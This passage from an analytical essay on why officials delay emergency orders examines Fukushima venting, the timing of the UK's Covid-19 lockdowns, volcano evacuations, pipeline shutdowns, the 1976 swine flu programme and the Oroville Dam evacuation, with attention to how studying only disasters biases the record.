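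The company spent part of that time waiting for nearby residents to leave. Scientific American's *Chaos among Officials Bedeviled Japan During 2011 Tsunami Disaster* cites a report by INPO, a US nuclear industry body, which found that the company delayed venting until it was sure about the evacuation, and that this led to disagreement with government officials. This deliberate wait differed from hesitation out of fear of blame. It also differed from the dam example, where the mayor waits for information, because waiting at Fukushima reduced the harm that the order itself would do. Steam released at 9 a.m. would reach fewer people than steam released at 3 a.m.

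Whether the wait was worth it depended on how likely the containment was to burst in the meantime. It had been under almost twice its design pressure since about 2:30 a.m., and nobody knew how long it would hold. It did not burst before the venting, but that does not show the risk was small.

The venting order was late partly because the evacuation was late, and a quicker evacuation would have removed much of the dilemma. The government ordered people within 3 kilometres to leave at 9:23 p.m., when only about a fifth of residents in the plant's host town knew there had been an accident. It did not extend the order to 10 kilometres until 5:44 a.m., when most people in that area first learned of the accident.

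Investigators also differ over the effect of Kan's visit. NAIIC concluded that it took up the site staff's time and confused the chain of command. TEPCO accepted that Yoshida and other managers had to attend to Kan, but found that preparations continued and that the visit did not directly delay the venting. TEPCO could have shifted some blame to Kan by blaming the visit for the delay, so its account is more believable on this point. The visit lasted 53 minutes, so it cannot explain much of the 14-hour delay.

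The evidence that TEPCO was reluctant to act is stronger for 2008, three years before the accident. Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, used court records to show that a calculation made for the company that year found a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, which was 10 metres above the sea. The company's tsunami specialists wanted to build defences. A senior executive, Sakae Muto, instead asked Japan's civil engineering society to study the question, and kept the existing design height until the society reported.

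One of the specialists testified that he was fairly sure the study would still predict a large tsunami. If he was right, TEPCO was waiting for information that would not change the decision. His group's manager saw the wait as "buying time". TEPCO replies that the calculation was hypothetical, because there was no agreed model of such an earthquake off Fukushima. Yoshida, who then headed the department responsible, was also sceptical of the forecast.

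The flooding cut the power, which made the vent valves hard to open. A company that puts off a precaution such as a sea wall can leave its staff unable to carry out a later emergency order quickly, even if they are willing. Building a sea wall is not itself an emergency order, however, and TEPCO might not have finished one by 2011.

### Whether earlier venting would have prevented the explosion

The explosion happened outside the containment, on an upper floor of the reactor building. Overheated fuel had reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, which leaked out, collected under the roof and ignited. Venting could have lowered the pressure that pushed hydrogen through the leaks, but it would not have removed hydrogen that had already escaped.

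The National Research Council judged that hydrogen had probably reached the building by 5:46 a.m., more than three hours before the first crew went in. The pressure had peaked at about 2:30 a.m., an hour after TEPCO obtained its approvals. Venting at 9 a.m. might have reduced the amount of hydrogen in the building, but there is no good reason to think it would have prevented the explosion. Venting before 2:30 a.m. would have had a better chance, but Yoshida would probably have had to start preparing on the evening of 11 March. The misunderstanding about the condenser may therefore have mattered more than the time spent on approvals.

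Events at the other reactors do not suggest that venting reliably prevents explosions. Workers vented Unit 3 at about 9:20 a.m. on 13 March, though they struggled to keep the valve open, and its building exploded the next day. They never managed to vent Unit 2, yet its building did not explode, probably because a panel had fallen out of the wall and let the hydrogen escape. Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor, but its building exploded on 15 March. NAIIC found that hydrogen had flowed back into it through pipes from Unit 3.

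The venting still served a purpose, which was to protect the containment. Events at Unit 2 show why that mattered. NAIIC's timeline records a mass discharge of radioactive material there at about 6 a.m. on 15 March.

### The seawater

Critics also accused TEPCO of delaying the use of seawater to save its investment, because salt water can permanently ruin a reactor. An official with that motive would be putting the public at risk to protect the company's property, so the private threshold for acting would clearly differ from the social one.

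The sequence of events gives this charge little support. Fire engines began pumping fresh water into Unit 1 from a tank near the hose connection at 5:46 a.m. on 12 March by most accounts, or at about 4 a.m. according to TEPCO's 2012 report. At about noon, while fresh water was still flowing, Yoshida ordered preparations for seawater, and the company's president approved. At 2:54 p.m., with the fresh water almost gone, Yoshida ordered the switch. The new line was nearly ready when the explosion at 3:36 p.m. wrecked the hoses. Workers had to clear radioactive debris and lay new hoses before seawater began to flow at 7:04 p.m.

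A longer delay had come the night before. At 5:12 p.m. on 11 March, Yoshida asked staff to consider using fire engines, but the accident procedures did not include this method, so no team was clearly responsible for it. The National Research Council found that practical preparations, such as laying hoses, did not begin until dawn.

TEPCO executives became reluctant to continue after seawater pumping had started. At a briefing at about 6 p.m., Prime Minister Kan had asked whether seawater could restart a nuclear chain reaction, not knowing that pumping was about to begin. At 7:25 p.m., Takekuro told TEPCO that Kan had not yet approved the seawater. Head office and the site agreed to suspend pumping. Executives expected the pause to be short and feared that going ahead without Kan's approval would damage their cooperation with the government. Some news organisations later reported that Kan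 had ordered the halt, but *Lessons From Fukushima* explains that he had not been told the pumping had started.

TEPCO's executives were deferring to an objection that Kan had not made. Okuyama quotes earlier investigators who criticised the company for habitually passing responsibility to the government, one of the ways of avoiding blame that Weaver described. TEPCO later accepted that head office had put outsiders' views above the site manager's judgement.

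Yoshida ignored the order to stop and kept the seawater flowing because he thought cooling the reactor mattered most. Kan eventually approved the injection. The order therefore did not interrupt cooling, though it would have if Yoshida had obeyed it. However, only a fraction of the water was reaching the reactor, since some of it was probably escaping through leaking hoses and open valves.

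## The first Covid-19 lockdown in the United Kingdom

The British government had weeks to decide on its first Covid-19 lockdown, and a committee of experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), advised it throughout. Prime Minister Boris Johnson ordered people to stay at home on 23 March 2020. A public inquiry chaired by Baroness Heather Hallett, a former judge, later examined whether the order came too late. Its *Module 2 Report* concluded in November 2025 that the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had all done "too little, too late".

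### The lost month

Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month". Scientists had learned that the virus was causing far more serious illness in China than official figures showed, and that it had spread abroad. All four governments also knew that, in their planners' reasonable worst-case scenario, up to 80 percent of the population would catch the virus.

To estimate deaths, ministers also needed to know what share of infected people would die. Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London published an estimate of about 1 percent on 11 February, which implied more than 500,000 British deaths in the worst case. But the committee of modellers that reported to SAGE did not include such estimates in its agreed statements until after 1 March. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson blamed the delay on the committee's caution, saying it wanted comparable figures from several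 independent groups first.

A second opinion could have caught a mistake, but it was unlikely to change what ministers should have done in February, because even half the estimated fatality rate would have meant more than 250,000 deaths.

Other gaps in knowledge were harder to fill. Laboratories had tested few people, so nobody knew how many were infected or how often people without symptoms passed on the virus. Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* (2025), written by barristers for bereaved families, quotes the Inquiry's finding that decision-makers failed to assume that people without symptoms were passing on the virus, and so did not appreciate how far it was spreading undetected.

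With so much unknown, a lockdown in February would have been hard to justify. New viruses sometimes fade out, and in 1976 the United States vaccinated tens of millions of people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. But Hallett's criticism of those weeks mostly concerns less disruptive steps. The governments knew that their system for testing and contact tracing was inadequate, and they did not plan how to impose or lift restrictions. Improving that system and planning for restrictions, like drafting the mayor's alert, are worth doing even when disaster is unlikely.

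Warnings also failed to reach the top of government. Health Secretary Matt Hancock assured Johnson's office that his department was managing the crisis effectively, an assurance the Inquiry found unjustified. Ireland (2025) reports in *Government response to COVID-19 was ‘too little too late’, inquiry concludes* that Johnson did not chair a meeting of the government's emergency committee, COBRA, until March.

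### The fear of starting too early

In early March, SAGE was still working out when restrictions should begin. On 5 March it asked Ferguson's group to compare possible triggers and timings by the next day. It also advised that shielding older and vulnerable people could start later than other measures, according to *SAGE 13 minutes* (2020).

BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports Hallett's finding that government scientists at first advised holding restrictions back until infections were nearer their peak. This was partly to build up herd immunity, which is when so many people are immune that the virus can no longer spread easily. The scientists also feared that the public would tire of restrictions. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, warned on 9 March that people would find the measures hard to sustain if the country acted too early.

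The argument about fatigue depends on knowing how long people will comply and when the epidemic will peak, and the advisers knew neither. With that knowledge, a government that could expect only twelve weeks of compliance should use those weeks when they will prevent the most deaths. At its meeting on 13 March, SAGE described the evidence that people tire of quarantine as weak, though intuitive (*SAGE 15 minutes*, 2020). It added that such fatigue was no reason to delay measures that the state of the epidemic called for.

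The advisers were also wrong about the timing. On 10 March SAGE thought Britain was four or five weeks behind Italy. Three days later, according to *SAGE 15 minutes*, it realised its data were five to seven days old and there were more cases than it had expected. Ferguson later estimated that infections had been doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days, so week-old figures would have shown less than a third of the current total. Unlike most participants in the experiments, SAGE's modellers understood exponential growth, but they were using out-of-date case counts and underestimated the growth rate.

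Until about 13 March, ministers had not received urgent scientific advice to lock down. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser at the time, says experts "advised us to do almost nothing". He has an interest in blaming them, but the minutes partly support him.

Hallett holds ministers responsible for part of this, because they never gave SAGE clear objectives and kept saying that they were "following the science". Scientists can estimate how many people will die under each option, but they cannot say when to act unless ministers decide how to weigh those deaths against closed schools and lost jobs. In terms of the cost-loss rule, SAGE was estimating the probability of disaster without knowing the action threshold.

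### From advice to compulsion

On 16 March Johnson asked everyone to avoid unnecessary contact and travel, stay away from pubs and theatres, and work from home if they could. If anyone in a household had symptoms, the whole household was to isolate for 14 days. According to INGSA's *16 March 2020* (2020), modelling suggested this approach could cut the death toll from 260,000 to 20,000.

That day's scientific advice went further than Johnson did. PoliticsHome reported that the earlier plan to isolate people with symptoms and their households, and to shield the vulnerable, was "very unlikely to prevent critical care facilities being overwhelmed". The advisers wanted social distancing for the whole population and school closures as soon as practical. The government closed schools, pubs and restaurants on 20 March, and Johnson announced the lockdown three days later.

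On 18 March SAGE advised that reliable data on the health effects of voluntary measures would take two to three weeks, too late to guide decisions about the pressure on hospitals. Polls and travel data could show sooner whether people were keeping apart, but not whether this was reducing infections enough. Ministers therefore had no good reason to wait a week to find out whether voluntary measures were enough. On 23 March SAGE concluded that the virus was spreading faster than it had assumed, and that London's hospitals could run out of capacity within ten days.

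Hallett accepts that ministers "had no choice by then", but says their own earlier failures had put them in that position. She thinks the lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary, if the advice of 16 March had come sooner, when fewer people were infected. The government would at least have had time to find out what the milder measures achieved. Taking a mild measure early can therefore give a government information it needs to decide on a harsher one, which it would not get by waiting.

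### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have started a week earlier. Its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) states that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48 percent according to Hallett.

The number comes from a computer model of the epidemic. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) divided the population by age, treated care homes separately and modelled each of England's seven health regions on its own. People in the model catch the virus, become infectious, and then recover or die, some after a hospital stay. The researchers adjusted the model to match records of deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds and test results, then reran it with the first restrictions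 starting a week earlier or later.

| Start of restrictions | Deaths in England by 1 July 2020 | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual dates | 48,600 | – |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

By these figures, starting a week earlier would have prevented about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths, and waiting another week would have added about 84,000. The end date mattered much less, since keeping the lockdown for two more weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December. The ranges in the table assume that the model is correct, so the real uncertainty is larger.

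The statistics regulator criticised the Inquiry's summary as overconfident for saying that modelling "has established" the reduction in deaths (Humpherson, 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). Humpherson had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. In the modelled scenario, people start distancing on 9 March, four days after England's first recorded death, and lock down on 16 March. Moving only the lockdown would presumably have saved fewer lives.

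In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah replied for the Inquiry that the word "established" had been too definitive, but that the conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports a broader objection from two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson. They argue that a scenario is not a prediction, and that nobody can test how the public would have reacted to earlier restrictions. The uncertainty about public reaction is a real weakness, because people might have been less willing to stay at home when hardly anyone had died. Heneghan and Jefferson also wrongly say that no peer-reviewed journal published the model, which appeared in *Science Translational Medicine* in July 2021.

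The estimate also covers only the first wave, and the Inquiry does not claim that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths over the whole pandemic. Knock and colleagues note that locking down earlier could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions had also come sooner.

A week's delay also mattered in other models. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* estimated that England would have had 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June if voluntary and compulsory measures had both started a week earlier. Full lockdown could also have lasted 35 days instead of 69.

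Sen Pei, Jeffrey Shaman and colleagues at Columbia University did a similar calculation for the United States in 2020, using each county's reported cases and data on people's movements. In an early version, reported in The Week's *Researchers estimate earlier lockdowns could have prevented tens of thousands*, they estimated that starting social distancing and lockdowns a week earlier would have prevented roughly 36,000 deaths, and starting them on 1 March about 83 percent of the deaths. Johns Hopkins' review of the study, *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, warned that it combined different measures and that its results applied mainly to large, densely populated cities.

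These studies support each other less than they seem to. If infections triple in a week and restrictions then stop the growth, any model will estimate that starting a week earlier prevents a large share of the deaths. None of the models can show how people would have behaved if restrictions had started earlier.

### Whether infections were already falling

Knock and colleagues concluded that only a full lockdown brought R, the average number of people each infected person infects, below 1. Below that level an epidemic shrinks. But their model allowed the trend in transmission to change on only 12 dates, chosen to match government decisions. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt the model so that the trend could change at any time. They also lengthened the assumed time between infection and hospital admission, which Knock and colleagues had set too short.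 A longer delay means that the people in hospital on a given day caught the virus earlier.

With these changes, R was probably below 1 some days before the lockdown began. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, used death records and a simpler method and also found that fatal infections were falling before the lockdown. Wood and Wit conclude that the model of Knock and colleagues is not a sound basis for estimating how many people would have died if the lockdown had started on another date.

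If they are right, the voluntary measures and people's own caution had probably turned the epidemic around before the stay-at-home order, though the order may have made infections fall faster. That would weaken the claim that imposing the order a week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives, but it would support Hallett's suggestion that milder measures might have been enough if they had started sooner.

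Ministers could not have known on 23 March whether infections were falling, because people who die of Covid-19 usually do so weeks after catching it. Deaths did not peak until early April. Waiting for deaths to fall would have avoided a lockdown if Wood and Wit are right, but could have led to tens of thousands more deaths if Knock and colleagues are right.

### The second wave

The government's lack of knowledge explains much of the delay in March 2020 but far less of the delay that autumn, when it had more testing, better surveillance and the experience of one lockdown.

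| | March 2020 | Autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of infections | Few tests, and modelling data up to a week old | Much better testing and surveillance |
| Effect of a lockdown | Untried in Britain | Known from the spring |
| Public compliance | Advisers feared fatigue | Most people had complied with the first lockdown |
| Scientific advice | Moved towards strict measures in mid-March | SAGE proposed a short lockdown in September |
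| National lockdown in England | 23 March | 5 November |

Knock and colleagues estimate that R had risen above 1 in every English region by mid-August. On 14 September the government limited gatherings to six people. A week later SAGE advised ministers to consider a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to bring infections down quickly. Johnson instead introduced local tiers of restrictions on 14 October. These measures slowed the virus in most regions, but Knock and colleagues estimate that they did not bring R below 1. On 31 October Johnson announced a second national lockdown.

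Hallett calls the repeated failures "inexcusable". The Inquiry found that Johnson "repeatedly changed his mind" about tougher restrictions in September and October. He had the warning, and it was much less ambiguous than in the spring, so this delay came mainly at the authorising stage.

The Inquiry's findings do not show why Johnson hesitated. A spokesperson for bereaved families told the BBC that he had "pandered to his critics". If so, he was trying to avoid blame. He also had better reasons to hesitate than in March. The harm done by the first lockdown was now visible, and the disease had become less deadly as treatment improved. Knock and colleagues estimate that the share of infected people who died fell from 1 percent to 0.79 percent during the first wave. But vaccines were now in late trials, so postponing infections was more likely to prevent deaths altogether.

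There is also some dispute over whether the second lockdown came too late. *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths* compared several possible dates and found that 5 November was close to the best for reducing deaths and pressure on hospitals. A short lockdown lowers infections only for some months, so the benefit of one in September might have ended in midwinter. Hallett makes the slightly different claim that a circuit breaker lockdown in September could have made the November lockdown shorter and less severe, or possibly unnecessary.

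The other nations made different choices with similar information. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures, and Hallett found that cases there grew more gradually and that it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Wales imposed a circuit breaker, but too late to reduce infections significantly, and had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations from August to December. In Northern Ireland, ministers let restrictions lapse for a week, and cases rose by 25 percent. The nations differed in other ways too, so timing may not explain all of these results.

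In December 2020 a more transmissible variant spread from Kent while all four governments were still planning to relax the rules for Christmas. They changed course only when infections had reached critical levels, and another lockdown followed in January 2021.

### The harm done by lockdown

Some academics think the Inquiry has paid too little attention to the harm restrictions did. Collateral Global's *Analysis of UK Covid Inquiry*, an open letter to Hallett, calls the Inquiry biased and points out that it began with petitions from bereaved families. But Hallett acknowledges that lockdowns disrupted childhood, delayed treatment for other illnesses, damaged mental health and increased inequality. She says the Inquiry does not advocate lockdowns, though it rejects the view that the order of 23 March was wrong.

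Wood and Wit cite research suggesting that the British population could lose at least 9 million years of life to the economic shock of 2008, through greater poverty and inequality. It would have lost about 3 million to an epidemic with minimal restrictions. Wood and Wit do not claim that lockdown will do as much damage as 2008, but the Bank of England described the economic shock from lockdown and other Covid measures as the largest in 300 years.

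The comparison does not isolate the harm done by the stay-at-home order. A severe epidemic would have damaged the economy even without the order, because frightened people would have stayed away from shops and workplaces. If Wood and Wit are right that people had changed their behaviour enough to bring R below 1 before the lockdown, some of the economic damage had also begun by then.

If lockdown did great harm, that is a reason to avoid it or keep it short, but it does not show that ministers were right to impose it late. Delay would have helped if it had offered a good chance of avoiding lockdown. If a lockdown was coming anyway, starting it a week earlier could have halved its length, so the more harm each day did, the stronger the case for starting early.

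There is also little sign that ministers delayed because they had carefully weighed the harm a lockdown would do. On 13 March, SAGE discussed the social and health harms of shielding older people. But Hallett found that none of the four governments had examined the wider effects of a lockdown seriously enough, especially on children and vulnerable people, or had a plan for ending it. Ministers may have feared the harm without a clear idea of how great it would be.

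Officials have little time to assess such costs once an emergency has begun. The Inquiry recommended a legal duty in England to assess how decisions affect children's rights. UK Government (2026) rejected the duty, partly because it could become a mechanical exercise, and noted the Inquiry's observation that many decision-makers may have felt they had no time for formal assessments during the pandemic. It accepted that the government of 2020 had responded too slowly, which was easy for ministers to admit because they belonged to a different party.

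## Prompt orders, false alarms and the problem of studying only disasters

Governments hold inquiries after disasters, but they don't investigate why a mayor ignored a sensor reading if the dam held. The published record therefore contains many misses and a few expensive false alarms, but hardly any warnings that officials rightly ignored. This is selection by outcome, which means choosing cases to study according to how they ended. Unlike hindsight bias, which distorts the view of a single case, selection by outcome distorts the whole collection, even if every inquiry in it is fair.

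Suppose officials in many towns receive 1,000 ambiguous warnings, of which 20 come before a real disaster. They order an evacuation 100 times and wait the other 900, and they are no better than chance at telling which warnings are serious. On average, the results would be as follows.

| | Disaster follows | No disaster follows |
|---|---|---|
| Officials wait | 18 | 882 |
| Officials order an evacuation | 2 | 98 |

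Officials waited 90 percent of the time, whether or not a disaster followed. Someone who read only the inquiries into the 18 misses would see that officials had waited every time, perhaps because they believed a harmless explanation, and might conclude without good evidence that believing such explanations is a mistake. The misses also don't prove that waiting was a bad policy. If an evacuation does 1 unit of harm and prevents 20 in a real disaster, as in the dam example, evacuating all 1,000 times would do 1,000 units of harm to prevent 400.

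Real records rarely allow such a count. A partial remedy is to compare misses with prompt orders and false alarms in similar situations.

### Two volcanoes

*Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) gives a detailed timeline of the volcano's crisis on this French Caribbean island. Instruments normally recorded about 15 earthquakes a month at the volcano, but in March 1976 they recorded 607. On 8 July, an unexpected explosion frightened about 25,000 people into leaving without an order. The prefect, who represented the French state on the island, moved patients out of hospitals but two days later asked everyone else to return to normal life. No disaster followed, so the prefect successfully waited out this warning.

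Scientists disagreed about whether magma was rising or heat was only turning groundwater into steam, as it had in a short eruption in 1956. On 10 August John Tomblin, who ran a seismic research unit in Trinidad, estimated a 25 percent chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50 percent chance of a large eruption, or 12.5 percent overall. Scientists then reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which suggested that new magma was close to the surface. On 15 August the prefect ordered everyone in the danger zone to leave. By that evening about 73,600 people had left, without injuries, and about 2,000 refused to go.

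No large eruption came. The glass turned out to be from an eruption in about 1530. The evacuation lasted four to six months and cost about $342 million at 1976 exchange rates, not counting uninsured belongings.

At Tomblin's odds, the order was still easy to justify. With a 12.5 percent chance of a large eruption, spending $342 million made sense if the evacuation would have prevented at least $2.7 billion in harm, or $37,000 for each evacuee. If a large eruption would have killed one evacuee in ten, the order was worth giving if preventing a death was worth more than $370,000. Waiting for better evidence was also risky, because many scientists thought the most violent explosion would probably come at the very start of an eruption, as it had on nearby Martinique in 1902, leaving no time to evacuate.

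In November, an international committee endorsed the August order but recommended that people go home. Hincks and her colleagues later asked seven volcanologists how much weight each observation deserved, and combined the answers in a statistical model. For 31 August 1976, the model gave probabilities of about 40 percent for a magmatic eruption and 50 percent for no eruption. But the volcanologists knew how the crisis had ended, and conceded that they could not fully recreate the thinking of 1976.

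Residents judged the order more harshly. Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, report that many people still think officials exaggerated the danger for political reasons. The evacuation reinforced an existing plan to move the banana port away from Basse-Terre, the island's administrative capital, and the town's economy suffered badly. Chenet, Grancher and Redon (2014), in *Main issues of an evacuation in case of volcanic crisis*, report that evacuees also remember hasty decisions.

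The prefect may have added to the distrust by saying, the day after the order, that the chance of nothing happening was 1 in 10,000. That estimate would look wrong if no disaster came, whereas an estimate of a one-in-eight chance of disaster could still be right.

Nine years later, officials in Colombia waited. An eruption of Nevado del Ruiz could melt the volcano's ice cap and send mud down the river valleys. Geologists had mapped this danger before the volcano erupted, but officials in the town of Armero never recognised it, according to the National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano* (1991).

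The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991), a chapter of the same study, reconstructs the events of 13 November 1985. The volcano sent up a column of ash at about 3 p.m. An emergency committee in the regional capital, Ibagué, met at 5 p.m. and named Armero among the towns that should prepare to evacuate. At about 7:30 p.m. the Red Cross in Ibagué reportedly radioed its Armero office to order an evacuation. But nobody seems to have warned the residents systematically. A priest and radio announcers told them to stay calm, the ash stopped falling, and a storm cut off the electricity.

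The main eruption began just after 9 p.m. At about 9:45 p.m. the regional civil defence director tried to order an evacuation by radio but could not reach Armero. The mud arrived some time after 11 p.m. and killed about 22,000 people in the town. Local officials may have had up to an hour and three quarters to raise the alarm, and many residents could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour. The mayor was telling someone over his radio that he saw little danger when the mud swept him away. He had reportedly expected a slow flow that would leave plenty of time.

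Voight (1990), in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, concludes that the government was unwilling to bear the cost of an early evacuation or a false alarm, and calls the catastrophe "a calculated risk". An early evacuation might have lasted for months, as on Guadeloupe, whereas leaving for one night would have cost little. Waiting until the mud started to move could therefore have been the better plan if there had been a reliable way to warn the town. Officials were due to meet on 15 November to discuss how to pass a warning to the public. Until they had settled that, waiting could lose almost everything an evacuation would save.

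When Nevado del Ruiz erupted again four years later, an evacuation succeeded and nobody died, according to PreventionWeb's *A lesson in vulnerability*.

### Two pipelines

The Canadian company Enbridge ran its Line 6B oil pipeline in Michigan from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. The pipe burst near Marshall at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, during a planned shutdown. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), describes how the staff explained the alarms away.

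Within minutes an alarm indicated that a large volume of oil was missing. The analyst on duty attributed the alarm to column separation, in which pressure falls and a pocket of vapour breaks up the oil in the pipe. The alarm then cleared, as it does whenever the oil stops flowing, and the operators stopped worrying.

The next shift restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. Company procedures required a shutdown if operators could not close the gap in the oil within 10 minutes. Instead, a shift leader used a draft procedure that allowed more time, and the operators pumped for an hour. One operator said that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking. One of the two." They were pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but only 71,000 gallons in total had reached the far end. After a shutdown, the staff tried again for half an hour.

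Later that morning, a shift leader asked whether to send someone to walk along the pipe. A regional manager didn't think so, partly because nobody had called the company about a smell, and was willing to allow a third restart. But residents had been calling emergency services since the previous evening, and firefighters had searched for a gas leak without finding one. Enbridge learned of the spill from an employee of another utility at 11:17 a.m., more than 17 hours after the pipe burst.

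The two restarts released 81 percent of the 843,000 gallons spilled. If the staff had left the line off, about 160,000 gallons would have spilled. By 2012 the cleanup had cost more than $767 million. About 320 people reported symptoms of exposure to the oil, though nobody died. The NTSB blamed "pervasive organizational failures" at Enbridge.

The 10-minute rule came from a 1991 spill in Minnesota. Staff in the same control room blamed column separation and faulty instruments and pumped oil into a broken pipe for more than an hour, according to an NTSB account quoted by The Tyee (2012), a Canadian news site.

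The staff who restarted the line seem to have treated a running pipeline as normal and a longer shutdown as needing a reason. Omission bias does not explain the restarts, because the line was already off and leaving it off would have been the omission.

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on an office computer system. The chief executive described the response to Congress in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021). The employee told a control room supervisor, who ordered the pipeline shut down, although nobody yet knew how far the attackers had got. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 a.m. and had closed all 5,500 miles by 6:10. Every employee has the authority to stop work that seems unsafe, so the supervisor did not have to wait for an executive.

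The company did not begin restarting the whole system until the evening of 12 May. Meanwhile, drivers bought fuel in a panic, prices rose and many filling stations ran out. The company also paid a $4.4 million ransom, though the government recovered most of the bitcoins.

At a Senate hearing published as *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), Senator Rob Portman criticised Colonial for leaving a remote-access account without multifactor authentication (a second check on who is logging in), but called disconnecting the system an appropriate response. The federal pipeline regulator later proposed penalties of $986,400, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *PHMSA Issues Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline Company*. It alleged that Colonial had not prepared properly to shut down and restart the system by hand, and that this had made the shortages worse, but it did not fault the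 decision to shut down.

Blount said the response had kept the malware from spreading, but he had an interest in defending the decision, and nobody can know what the attackers would have reached if the pipeline had kept running. The two companies also faced different kinds of warning. A ransom note leaves no doubt that someone has attacked, whereas a missing volume of oil could have been caused by a vapour pocket.

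### Swine flu and Oroville

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of influenza. Laboratories identified a swine virus that seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that more than 200 soldiers had caught it, but nobody found it spreading outside the base. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million.

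Vaccinations began in October, and more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December, when the government suspended the programme. No epidemic had appeared, and doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse and occasionally kill. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 in all.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the programme for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) and criticised officials for deciding more in March than they had to and for not planning how to reconsider. Making the vaccine takes months, so delaying production would have used up lead time, but officials could have stored the vaccine and delayed injections until the virus appeared somewhere else. David Sencer, who had proposed the programme as head of the Centers for Disease Control, lost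 his job in 1977 but was still defending the decision thirty years later.

The evacuation below Oroville Dam in February 2017 was also a false alarm. Five days earlier, operators had found a large hole in the dam's main spillway, the concrete channel that carries away excess water. They later let the reservoir run over an emergency spillway that nobody had ever used. On the morning of 12 February, geologists noticed the water was eroding the hillside back towards the emergency spillway much faster than expected. By about 2 p.m. they feared for the spillway's safety and estimated that the erosion would reach its base in two hours. According to Sorensen and Mileti, people at the top of the dam discussed when to call the situation an emergency and who had the power to decide.

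Butte County's sheriff, Kory Honea, thought the incident was nearly over and had stopped at the command post on his way home to thank the staff. The incident commander, unaware that Honea was standing behind him, asked whether the sheriff knew about the erosion. At a meeting that began at 3:30 p.m., a dam safety official said the erosion was advancing 30 feet an hour and had about 30 feet left. Honea asked whether anyone could give him a reason not to evacuate. Nobody did, and at about 3:50 p.m. he decided to order the evacuation.

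About 188,000 people had to leave. The spillway held, and most could return two days later. Much of the later criticism fell on the state agency that owned the dam, not on the sheriff.

Yet the order looks prompt partly because the spillway held. If the official's estimate had been right, the spillway could have failed at about 4:50 p.m. Butte County sent its first public message at 4:21 p.m., which would have given the nearest residents about half an hour's warning. If the spillway had failed, an inquiry would probably have focused on the hours before that message and on the lack of a map showing the areas that would flood.

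### Four comparisons

| Case | Who bore the cost of acting | Could officials undo it? | Who had authority? | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Soufrière | Evacuees and local businesses | Partly, as the economic damage lasted | The prefect | Steam without rising magma |
| Nevado del Ruiz | Residents | Yes, if they left for one night | Unclear, with several agencies involved | Only ash, or a minor flood |
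| Line 6B | Enbridge and its customers | Yes | Unclear in practice | Column separation |
| Colonial | The company and drivers | Yes, but it took days | The supervisor | None for the ransom note |
| Swine flu | Taxpayers and people the vaccine harmed | Not once people had been injected | The president | A virus confined to one base |
| Oroville | Residents | Yes, within days | The sheriff, once he took charge | None by mid-afternoon |

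These cases do not show the expected pattern, in which orders that are easier to undo are also easier to give. The staff restarted Line 6B twice, although leaving it off was the most reversible choice in the table. Injecting 40 million people was the least reversible, and the government went ahead within months.

Who bore the losses may explain some of these decisions but not others. In May 1976 the French president visited Guadeloupe and asked for a policy of zero risk. An evacuation there placed little burden on people in Paris, which may have made the order easier to give. But Enbridge had to pay for the spill as well as for any shutdown, and Armero's mayor died in the mud. Neither stood to gain from missing a real emergency, so a gap between private and public losses cannot explain what either did that night.

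A harmless explanation was available in both delayed cases, but also on Guadeloupe and at Fort Dix, where officials acted anyway. People may have responded differently because they had different past events in mind. Scientists on Guadeloupe remembered the 1902 eruption on Martinique, and American health officials remembered 1918. Some officials around Armero remembered a recent flood that had done only modest damage, and Enbridge's analysts were used to column separation.

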